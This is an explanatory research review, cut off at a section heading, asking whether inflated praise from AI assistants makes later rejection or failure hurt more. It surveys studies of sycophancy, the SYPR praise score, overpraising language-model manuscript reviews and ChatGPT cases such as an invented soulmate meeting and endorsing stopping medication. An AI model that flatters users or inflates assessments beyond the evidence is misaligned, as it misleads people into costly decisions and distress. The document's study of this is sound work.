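# Does Inflated AI Praise Make Failure Hurt More? Expectation Disconfirmation and Well-Being

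## The question and what would count as harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often judge people's work, plans and abilities more favourably than the evidence warrants. These inflated assessments are a form of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or praise its user beyond what the facts support. People who receive inflated assessments go on to submit manuscripts, sit exams and start businesses, and many of these attempts fail. It seems plausible that the earlier praise makes the failure hurt more. The empirical questions are whether it does, and whether any extra hurt is large and lasting enough to count as harm.

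The hypothesis is a chain of five links:

1. An AI system gives a person an inflated assessment.
2. The person's expectation rises. An expectation is what the person believes will happen, ideally expressed as a probability. It is distinct from what the person hopes for or feels entitled to.
3. An adverse outcome arrives, such as a rejection letter, a low grade or a bankruptcy.
4. The gap between outcome and expectation causes disappointment, the unpleasant feeling that follows an outcome worse than expected.
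5. The disappointment lowers the person's well-being for long enough to matter.

All five links have to hold for the same people, and one can fail even when the link before it is strong. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), 28 people did a pointing task, with sham AI support in two of the three conditions. They expected to perform much better with the supposed AI, but their ratings after the task did not differ between conditions. Nobody failed at anything they cared about, so the result has little bearing on disappointment itself, but it does show the risk of assuming that later links hold because earlier ones do.

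### An author and a journal

Suppose an author's manuscript has a 10% chance of acceptance at a journal. The author would estimate the chance at 15% after neutral feedback, or 35% after praise from an AI system. The journal then rejects the manuscript.

The result falls 35 percentage points short of what the praised author expected, but the praise accounts for only 20 of those points. Five come from the author's own optimism. The other ten reflect the manuscript's real chance of acceptance, so the result would fall ten points short of even a perfectly informed author's expectation. The praised author still thought rejection was more likely than acceptance, so the rejection did not contradict a firm belief in success. The praise also did not cause the rejection, which had a 90% chance of happening anyway.

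Calling the AI's feedback inflated requires a standard to compare it with. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score the praise in a model's response, estimate how much the situation warrants, and count only the excess as sycophantic. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the person, so warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but are excessive for an engineer. This standard works well for judging whether praise is socially appropriate, but it suits the author's case less well because a journal does not lower its standards for beginners. Encouragement that is fair to a first-time writer can still leave that writer expecting far too much. The chain therefore depends on whether the assessment is more favourable than the evidence about the manuscript's prospects supports.

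The opposite of an inflated assessment is calibrated feedback. In a 2026 study, Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, looked for "praise proportional to the merit of ideas" (quoted by the software developer Willison on a weblog). In the example, the neutral feedback serves as the calibrated feedback.

### Harm as a comparison

AI praise harms a rejected author if the rejection leaves them worse off than the same rejection would have after calibrated feedback. The author's unhappiness alone is not evidence that the praise did harm, because rejection makes most people unhappy whatever they heard beforehand.

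This definition adapts philosophers' counterfactual comparative account. On Hanna's (2015) formulation in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall if the person's life goes worse with it than it would have gone without it. Under some rival accounts, an event is harmful simply if it causes a bad state. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that one such definition cannot distinguish losses caused by an assistant from those caused by market fluctuations. The rejection letter is comparable to the market fluctuations, because it is bad for the author mostly for reasons unrelated to the AI.

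It is hard to determine what would have happened without the chatbot. The author might have shown the manuscript to a kind friend instead and come away with an estimate of 40%. On a plain reading of the counterfactual account, the AI's praise then did no harm, because the alternative was worse. Philosophers call cases with such a backup cause preemption. Preemption is one of many objections to counterfactual accounts, which are still dominant according to the abstract of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

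*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets out a contrastive version that avoids the problem of the friend by naming the alternative. An event harms someone only if that event, rather than a specified other event, causes one outcome rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first outcome. If the alternative is calibrated feedback from the same assistant, what the friend would have said no longer matters. This is also the alternative that a developer can actually choose.

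Other comparisons are legitimate for other questions. The trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomised 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. The three AI groups held 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI could turn out worse off than one group and no different from another. The neutral group is the relevant comparison for the present hypothesis, because a challenging AI differs from a flattering one by more than the absence of flattery, and people with no AI also miss any benefit of conversation.

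An experimenter also can't simply use an ordinary assistant as the neutral condition. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of one model that differed only in their standing instructions. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a benchmark where 50% would be neutral. The version instructed to put accuracy first agreed 54.8% of the time. But people who discussed policy questions with that version rated its respectfulness 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and Naveed and Fain could not tell whether its disagreement or its manner caused the lower rating. A trial comparing warm praise with cool accuracy would have the same problem with rejected authors, so the calibrated feedback has to be as friendly as the inflated feedback.

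An event can also harm someone in one respect and still benefit them overall. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh) gives the case of a footballer who twists an ankle while scoring an important goal and earns a bonus for it. The injury is a harm, though the player may be better off on the whole. The praised author may likewise have enjoyed the praise and several hopeful months before the letter came. The five-link chain concerns only the harm, so a verdict on the praise as a whole would also have to count those benefits.

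Several widely reported cases look like examples of the chain, but the comparison shows that they can settle little. Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports on the screenwriter Micky Small, to whom ChatGPT gave a date, a time and a beach where a soulmate would be waiting. Small went, nobody came, and she sat in her car sobbing. "I was devastated," she said. A month later the same thing happened at a bookstore. This is good evidence that hopes raised by a chatbot can end in severe distress. But the chatbot also invented the meeting. If it had been honest, there would have been no meeting to fail, so the case offers no "same outcome" to compare. A journal's rejection does allow that comparison, because it would arrive whatever the chatbot had said.

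AFP's *'I applied to be pope'* describes a man named Millar who came to believe he was a scientific genius while using ChatGPT. He is now broke, estranged from family and friends, and depressed. Losing his money or his family could each explain the depression, even if disappointed expectations played no part.

Complaints are also weak evidence of whether inflated praise causes harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own reports, found that about 0.26% of users worried that sycophancy inflates people's self-importance or distorts how they see themselves. Many more just found the flattery irritating. The low figure is only weak reassurance, because users who believe the praise have nothing to complain about, and a high figure would be equally weak evidence of harm. Since the same person can't go through the same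 rejection after each kind of feedback, the practical substitute is to assign feedback at random and compare groups of people who then meet similar outcomes.

### Two routes to harm

Praise could leave the rejected author worse off in two ways. First, the same letter with the same practical consequences could feel worse to an author who expected more. The five links describe this effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues point to psychological research that suggests a variant of it, in which excessive praise, especially praise of the person ("You are brilliant"), ties self-worth to success and reduces resilience after failure. An author could suffer in that way without ever having believed in a 35% chance.

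In the other, the author risks more because of the praise. Suppose the author would give up a month's paid work to start a sequel only if acceptance seemed at least 25% likely. At an estimate of 15% the author keeps the paid work, and at 35% the author gives it up. Nine times in ten, the journal then rejects the submission, and the author has lost a month's pay. That loss leaves the author worse off even if the rejection hurts no more than it would have without the praise.

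Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, illustrate this second route with a user who plans to put all of their retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency. They argue that a bland endorsement from the AI might do little, while one that cites the user's financial expertise and earlier conversations would strengthen the user's confidence in going ahead. The paper is conceptual and leaves its propositions for others to test. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the behaviour occurs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its account of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, including by "urging impulsive actions". Users reported that the chatbot praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. These accounts don't establish how many people acted on such answers or what harm followed.

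The two routes need slightly different comparisons. To test the first, an investigator would want both groups to face the same rejection with the same stakes. To test the second, the investigator would have to let the stakes vary, because holding them equal would remove the effect under study.

Praise may also change the outcome, for instance if a flattered author revises less. Naveed and Fain found a hint of this in a short exercise where 198 people asked an AI for feedback on emails they had written. People who used an accuracy-first version of the AI added about 15 words on average, while those who used a mildly sycophantic version added about 7. But the finished emails did not differ detectably in graded quality.

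### Three kinds of well-being

"Worse off" needs a measure, and the candidates do not always move together. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines advise national statistical offices, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, the last being a sense of worth, meaning and purpose. For a person who has just had bad news, the first two matter most, along with a clinical measure that lies outside the OECD's scheme:

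- Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. The rejected author's affect probably drops within minutes of opening the letter.
- Life evaluation is a person's overall judgment of how well their life is going. One rejection may leave it untouched, unless writing is most of what the author lives for.
- Symptoms of depression or anxiety include low mood, poor sleep and persistent worry. Clinicians score them with standard questionnaires, usually over a period of a week or more.

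Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, participants' life satisfaction rose from 22.31 to 23.75 points between the first survey and the second. Their balance of positive over negative feelings rose by only 0.46 points, which chance could explain. Positive feelings alone rose by 1.59 points, so negative feelings apparently rose too. Because these are before-and-after changes across all the groups, they cannot show that the writing caused them. But a researcher who had measured only life satisfaction would have reached a different conclusion from one who had measured only feelings.

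The fifth link also contains the phrase "for long enough to matter", which has to become a number before anyone can test it. Clinical trials offer a model. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* set in advance the difference in social anxiety that it would treat as practically negligible, 3.32 points on a standard questionnaire. The two groups improved about equally, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.62 to 5.91 points, so the trial could not rule out a gap larger than the negligible one. A study of praise would need a similar threshold for each kind of well-being and a time at which to apply it. A bad evening is an ordinary part of submitting manuscripts, and few people would call it harm, but more would call it harm if depression scores were still raised a month later.

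### Where the evidence comes from

No single discipline studies the whole chain. Computer scientists supply most of the evidence for the first link by giving models work of known quality and scoring their praise. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study the second link by measuring people's beliefs before and after a conversation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), for example, 105 people tried to work out a hidden number rule with the help of a standard GPT model. Their confidence in their own hypothesis grew by 5.4 points between the first round and the third, about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, confidence in a guess about numbers is quite different from an expectation about one's career.

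Testing the third link requires records, such as acceptance rates, exam results and business failures, more than theory. For the fourth, marketing researchers have studied since the 1970s how satisfaction depends on the gap between what customers expect and what they get. Decision theorists added formal models of disappointment in the 1980s, and psychologists who study emotion have measured the feeling directly. The fifth link is studied in clinical psychology and in research on affective forecasting, which compares the feelings people predict with the feelings they later report. Chatbot trials that measure well-being over weeks are also relevant. Much of the work on the fourth and fifth links predates AI assistants, so applying it to AI praise requires an extra inference.

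A trial could connect these pieces of evidence by randomising AI praise and then following the recipients through a real adverse outcome. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the medical database PubMed, up to early December 2026, found no such trial, though one may exist elsewhere or under other keywords. The closest match was Naveed and Fain's writing experiment, which randomised the feedback people received on their own emails. It ended once they had revised the emails, which were never sent, so the writers' requests could not be refused.

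*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of the author and the journal. The researchers randomised 34,340 manuscripts, then excluded those whose authors had posted a new version before the feedback went out, which left 31,020. They sent authors AI feedback on about half of these and counted revisions over the following month. The feedback raised the revision rate by a relative 12.55%, or 0.005 extra revisions per paper. Journals will since have accepted or rejected many of these manuscripts, but the study did not record those decisions, what the authors expected or how they felt about the outcome. The feedback was also critique rather than praise, and authors in the control group received no message.

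## How AI praise is inflated and how far users believe it

The chain begins when an AI system inflates its assessment and the user's expectations rise as a result. Most research on sycophancy has examined neither step. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they covered. Forty-four covered models that give up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only 12 covered explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Only one covered models that lower their standards or adapt their feedback in ways that imply the user is competent. This implied praise matters here too, because an author can overrate a manuscript when an assistant leaves out criticisms.

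Results about one kind of sycophancy are a poor guide to another, so evidence that a model gives in on factual disputes doesn't show that it overpraises manuscripts. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual disputes and the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation.

### Measuring excess praise

The most direct measurement comes from SYPR, the scoring method of Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced earlier. It has three steps.

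1. **Observed praise (P).** A language model goes through the response sentence by sentence and marks any praise. It records whether the praise is for the person, the process or the outcome, and scores its intensity from 0 to 1. "That's correct" scores near the bottom. The intensities are then added up, so several mild compliments can outweigh one strong one.
2. **Warranted praise (W).** This depends on the quality of the contribution (V) minus the ability expected of the user (E), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. However far someone outperforms expectations, warranted praise can never exceed the ceiling α.
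3. **Excess praise (X).** X = max(0, P − W). A response with less praise than the situation warrants scores zero, so coldness cannot offset flattery elsewhere.

The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three targets of praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues chose the weights and the values of α and β to match human judgments of which responses went too far.

In an invented example, an experienced novelist with an expected ability of 0.7 shares a chapter of quality 0.4. The difference is −0.3, for which the curve allows, say, 0.3 units of praise. If the assistant's compliments add up to 1.1 units, the excess is 0.8. If a beginner with an expected ability of 0.2 shares the same chapter and gets the same compliments, the difference is +0.2, the curve might allow 0.9 units, and the excess falls to 0.2. A researcher interested in expectations could adapt the formula by replacing the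 user's expected ability with the publisher's standard, which is the same for both writers.

### How often models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues built 13,200 test cases by combining invented users with statements of varying quality. Half of the cases contained only the statement, and the other half added "What do you think?" The table shows the share of responses with excess praise according to SYPR.

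| Model | All responses | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

One of the GPT-5.4 figures is probably wrong. Its overall rate should be about 11%, the average of the two conditions, if each had the same number of cases, as the other three models' rates suggest. But asking has a consistent effect across all four models, and people who want feedback on a manuscript do ask.

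The subject makes a much bigger difference. Human annotators found excess praise in none of GPT-5.4's responses on economics, 1.0% on chemistry and 2.8% on school mathematics, but in 49.6% on moral reasoning and 26.2% on statements that sound deep but mean very little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, with 3.8% on economics and 29.6% on moral reasoning. Manuscripts and business plans seem closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, since they can't be checked against an answer key. But nobody in the test cases submitted their own story or plan, so the rates for such work could be higher or lower.

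The models also adjusted their praise very little to what the user had done. GPT-5.4, for example, praised the weakest contributions too much and the strongest too little. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted its cases into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

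Most of the praise was for the outcome ("That's a strong argument") rather than the person, so it is more relevant to expectations about a piece of work than to the worry about self-worth. The most common theme was insight. Depending on the model, 19.5% to 44.0% of responses called a contribution deep, original or nuanced, and most of this praise was apparently excessive. Praise for completing a task successfully was much more often deserved.

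The contrast between subjects is more reliable than any single percentage, because people evidently recognise excessive praise but draw the line in different places. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses independently, and their agreement was 0.742 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two schoolteachers with no training in the method agreed less well, at 0.581 with each other and 0.454 on average with the researchers. Given one response that the researchers had labelled excessive and one that they hadn't, SYPR would score the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. With the teachers' labels the figure was 84%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge.

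All of these were short exchanges with invented users. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure what praise does to the people who receive it.

### Models compared with people

An assistant can also inflate an assessment by endorsing what someone plans to do, which matters for an author who is thinking of giving up paid work. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and measured how often they explicitly approved of a user's action, as a share of the responses that either approved or declined to approve.

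Cheng and colleagues found that people approved of the action in 39% of 3,027 requests for everyday advice, and that the models' approval rate was 48% higher. The 48 is probably in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the average model at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was, and the models still approved in 51% of cases. According to Stanford University's account (2026), the widely quoted figure of 49% covers both sets together.

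Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These are strangers with no relationship to protect, and a friend would probably approve more often. The gap between an assistant and the people an author would otherwise have asked may therefore be smaller than 48 points.

### Scores for real manuscripts

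Peer review offers a firmer standard because the manuscripts receive actual decisions. The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores and its decisions, and several groups have had language models score the same papers.

Some models score bad papers almost as highly as good ones. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 ICLR papers to two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in some of the papers, and the models caught only 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims.

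*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that fully machine-written reviews gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that their scores for soundness, contribution and presentation hardly rose with quality. *PRISM* (2026) also found that human reviewers' comments differed between papers that were later accepted and rejected, while the models' assessments differed little.

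*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports the most dramatic figure, calculating that 95.8% of rejected papers would have counted as acceptable on the model's ratings. But the threshold was low. It was set at the score that at least 95% of accepted papers exceeded on human ratings, so some rejected papers would probably have exceeded it on human ratings too.

More recent models inflate their scores less. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had three models review 300 ICLR papers, 100 of them rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the rejected papers a median score of 4, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a median of 6 and gave 16 of them an 8.

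GPT-5.4 was as strict as human reviewers about rejected papers, but it overpraised about half of the moral arguments in the SYPR tests. Both the material and the model's role differed. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told the models to act as reviewers and gave them a rating scale, while an author who pastes in a manuscript and asks what the assistant thinks does neither. The ICLR comparisons therefore can't show what the same models would tell an author, and they cover only one kind of writing.

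An answer can also combine a strict score with warm words. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that treats the two separately. Numerical sycophancy means shifting a factual answer towards what the user believes, and verbal sycophancy means flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone. An assistant that told the manuscript's author "You have a 35% chance" would be inflating the number directly. Presumably, it more often calls the manuscript excellent and leaves the author to work out what that implies.

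### What praise should do to an expectation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how far a careful author would believe praise. That depends on how much more often the author thinks praise goes to manuscripts the journal would accept than to those it would reject.

The author in the running example starts with an estimated 15% chance that the manuscript is good. Suppose the author believes that the assistant praises 90% of good manuscripts and 30% of weak ones. Out of 1,000 similar manuscripts, 150 are good and 850 are weak, and the assistant praises 135 of the good ones and 255 of the weak ones. Since 135 of the 390 praised manuscripts are good, the author's estimate after praise rises to 135/390, or about 35%.

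Now suppose the assistant praises all 1,000 manuscripts and the author knows this. Since 150 of them are good, the author's estimate stays at 15%. The effect of praise falls quickly between these two cases. The table keeps the praise rate for good manuscripts at 90%.

| Share of weak manuscripts the author thinks get praised | Estimate after praise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 70% | 18% |
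| 90% | 15% |

Authors who know how often the assistant praises good and weak manuscripts aren't misled on average. If it praises only 30% of weak manuscripts, authors who get no praise should lower their estimates to about 2.5%, and the average estimate across all authors is still 15%. Authors are misled when the assistant is less selective than they think. If it praises 90% of all manuscripts, but authors believe it praises only 30% of weak ones, then 900 out of 1,000 authors will raise their estimates to 35%. They should have stayed at 15%, because the assistant praises good and weak manuscripts equally often.

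Inflation alone therefore doesn't raise expectations. If a reviewer adds two points to every score, anyone who knows this can still learn from the scores, because good papers still score higher than bad ones. An author can learn almost nothing from the near-constant 7 that Alharbi's models give, and would ignore it if they knew that.

### Do users discount the praise?

Some users clearly doubt the praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum check for flattery. They ask about things they already know, reword a question to see whether the answer flips, or put the same question to another model. Some pretend to be a different person. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it supported those too. Someone with that experience belongs near the bottom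 of the table above. But these are again users who have noticed the flattery, so we can't tell from them how common such scepticism is.

Experiments suggest that many people are less wary. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people discount approval from an AI. They showed 801 people a reply about an imagined conflict and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had, with identical wording. Approving replies made people feel more in the right, and the label made no significant difference. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, which fits the Bayesian account, in which approval counts for more when the adviser seems willing to disapprove.

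Discounting praise may also protect an author's estimate better than it protects their mood or their opinion of the assistant. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Fogg and Nass (1997), the first research on flattery by computers, for the finding that a computer's praise affects people's mood and judgments even when they recognise it as insincere. An author could therefore enjoy the compliment, think better of the assistant and still keep the estimate at 15%. In the chain described, disappointment follows only if the praise raises that estimate.

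### Experiments on what people believe

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was given no special instructions, told to affirm the person's view, or told to challenge it, depending on the group. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare. The sycophantic versions made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging versions did the opposite.

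The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result is the closest to the second link because it concerns how people see themselves. But someone can feel cleverer than average without expecting to do better on a particular exam or submission. The feeling also may not last, since the three-week trial of 1,400 adults found no effect on self-ratings.

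The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation, by comparing chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for manuscripts, a selective list of strengths would raise an author's hopes more than lavish compliments would.

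In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain why one-sided evidence is so persuasive. When someone states a hypothesis and the assistant replies with examples chosen to fit it, a person who takes them for a fair sample will grow more confident with each one, although such examples can't show whether the hypothesis is true. This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, because the person is reasoning correctly from a wrong assumption about how the evidence was chosen. A writer who thinks an assistant's praise is selective makes the same mistake.

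They tested this in the number-rule experiment mentioned earlier, which had 557 participants in all. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot then supplied further sequences over three rounds. The groups differed in how it chose them:

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
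|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Enthusiastic validation | 11.8% | not reported |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confidence rose only slightly with the ordinary chatbot, but people who used it finished far more confident than people who saw random sequences, and about a fifth as many of them found the rule. The puzzle accounts for much of this gap, since a few random even numbers are enough to disprove "goes up by two". Writers rarely get such decisive evidence about a manuscript before the journal's decision. Dropouts may also have distorted the gap, because 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

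Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. This result is more relevant than one from a puzzle because the conflicts were people's own. But participants were judging their past behaviour, so no later event would prove them wrong, as a rejection letter can for an author who hopes to be published.

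### An experiment with the opposite result

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a chat with an ordinary GPT model, or after a chat with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

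The ordinary model was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations were supportive and the gap did not change detectably. So sycophancy pushed people towards their leanings, but in the ordinary model the useful information outweighed this effect. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would drive people further apart.

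After talking to the ordinary model, people were more sure of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Their answers on those tasks had also improved, so some of the extra confidence was justified. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but improved accuracy less, which is much the same problem as the flattered author's. The difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

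### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, so some of the difference they found may come from the non-sycophantic model talking people out of their position. The same could be true of Rathje and colleagues' comparison of affirming and challenging chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in that work had no effect on political attitudes. An ordinary chatbot may leave people about where they would have been without it, but still more hopeful than they would be after calibrated feedback.

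The information the chatbots gave also differed. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot gave people little that could contradict their guess. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning, and people may give extra weight to points they had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on decisions better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted it least. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does. An assistant that politely lists only a manuscript's strengths could do more damage than one that gushes over it but then lists its real problems, which might leave the author better informed on balance.

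People may also have had less motive to believe flattery in the decision tasks, since few would be hurt to learn that they had misjudged a tax bill. Someone who has spent two years on a novel has a strong motive to believe praise for it, so praise may have a larger effect on how people judge their manuscripts than it had in the experiment. This is conjecture, because none of the 30 tasks asked people to judge their own work.

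Participants in these experiments did not forecast their own results either. Conlon and Schwardmann did ask them to forecast the value of a $100 investment in the S&P 500 share index three years later, but that outcome did not depend on their talent. The other measures were attitudes, self-ratings, guesses and choices.

The effect could be considerably smaller because believing in one's work is different from expecting it to succeed. In the Bayesian example, the journal accepts every good manuscript and no others, but real journals reject many good manuscripts. Suppose excellent manuscripts have a 40% chance of acceptance and the rest have a 5% chance. If praise makes the author 20 points more confident that the manuscript is excellent, the expected chance of acceptance rises by only 7 points (20 × 0.35). An author who fully believes the praise can still expect rejection if they know how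 often journals reject excellent work.

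## Expectation disconfirmation theory

If the praise works and raises the author's estimate from 15% to 35%, a rejection won't necessarily feel worse. Marketing researchers have spent decades on the similar question of whether a company that promises too much ends up with less satisfied customers. Their main answer is expectation disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in papers published in 1977 and 1980. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, reviews 325 studies of the theory and notes that Oliver advised against promoting high expectations. But the theory's equation doesn't justify that advice, and experiments have produced conflicting results about it.

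### Oliver's model

The model has four parts: the customer's expectation (E), perceived performance (P), disconfirmation (D), and satisfaction (S). Disconfirmation is the customer's judgment that the product was better or worse than expected. Several paths connect the four parts.

- Expectation raises satisfaction directly. Oliver borrowed this idea from adaptation level theory, in which people judge each new experience against a level formed by earlier ones. The expectation supplies that starting level.
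- Disconfirmation moves satisfaction up or down from there. A product that beats the expectation adds to satisfaction, and one that falls short subtracts from it.
- Performance and expectation together shape disconfirmation. Better performance makes a pleasant surprise more likely, while a higher expectation is harder to meet.
- Expectation may also colour perceived performance, as when an expensive label makes a wine taste better.

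Later work added a direct effect of performance on satisfaction. Tse and Wilton's laboratory experiment, in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (1988), found that perceived performance affected satisfaction over and above expectation and disconfirmation, so a good product can please someone who expected it to be exactly that good. TheorizeIt's reference page *Expectation confirmation theory* points out a related problem for the simplest version of the theory: a customer who expects bad service and gets it has had the expectation confirmed, but is unlikely to be satisfied. The same is true of an author who was sure of rejection and is rejected.

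Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation. The results supported the model both for people who had the injection and for people who did not. People who skipped the injection had no product to rate, so they could only be satisfied with their choice and how it turned out. That makes the study a little closer to the author's case than most consumer research. In the model, satisfaction then changes people's attitudes and their intention to buy again.

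### Why higher expectations can raise or lower satisfaction

The core of the model fits on one line:

S = k + bE + cD

Here k is a constant, b is the direct effect of expectation, and c is the effect of disconfirmation. Both b and c are positive. If disconfirmation is simply performance minus expectation, then D = P − E, and substituting gives:

S = k + bE + c(P − E) = k + (b − c)E + cP

Expectation now appears once, with the weight b − c. Raising expectation while performance stays the same increases satisfaction through b and decreases it through c, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

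Suppose praise raises an expectation by 20 points on a 100-point scale. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.5, satisfaction gains 4 points directly and loses 10 through disconfirmation, a net loss of 6. Swapping the two values gives a net gain of 6. If they are equal, satisfaction depends on performance alone. Schiebler uses this last case to argue that the theory needs some further process to predict anything beyond "people like things that perform well".

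The calculation changes if expectation also affects perceived performance. Let P = q + aE, where q is the performance someone with no expectation would perceive and a is how strongly expectation affects that perception. The net weight of expectation becomes b − c(1 − a). With b at 0.2, c at 0.5 and a at 0.3, the 20-point rise lowers satisfaction by 3 points instead of 6. For a rejection letter, a is probably close to zero, because the author can hardly misread the decision. It could be larger for a reviewer's lukewarm comments, because a hopeful author may read more encouragement into them than the reviewer intended.

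Adding Tse and Wilton's direct effect of performance, d, gives S = k + (b − c)E + (c + d)P. An analyst who knows only E, P and S can estimate the two combined weights but not b, c and d separately. Oliver saw a related problem in 1977 and proposed asking people directly whether the product was better or worse than expected. But b − c is enough for the present question, because the harm from praise depends on how S changes when E rises and P stays the same.

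### Assimilation, contrast and two alternatives

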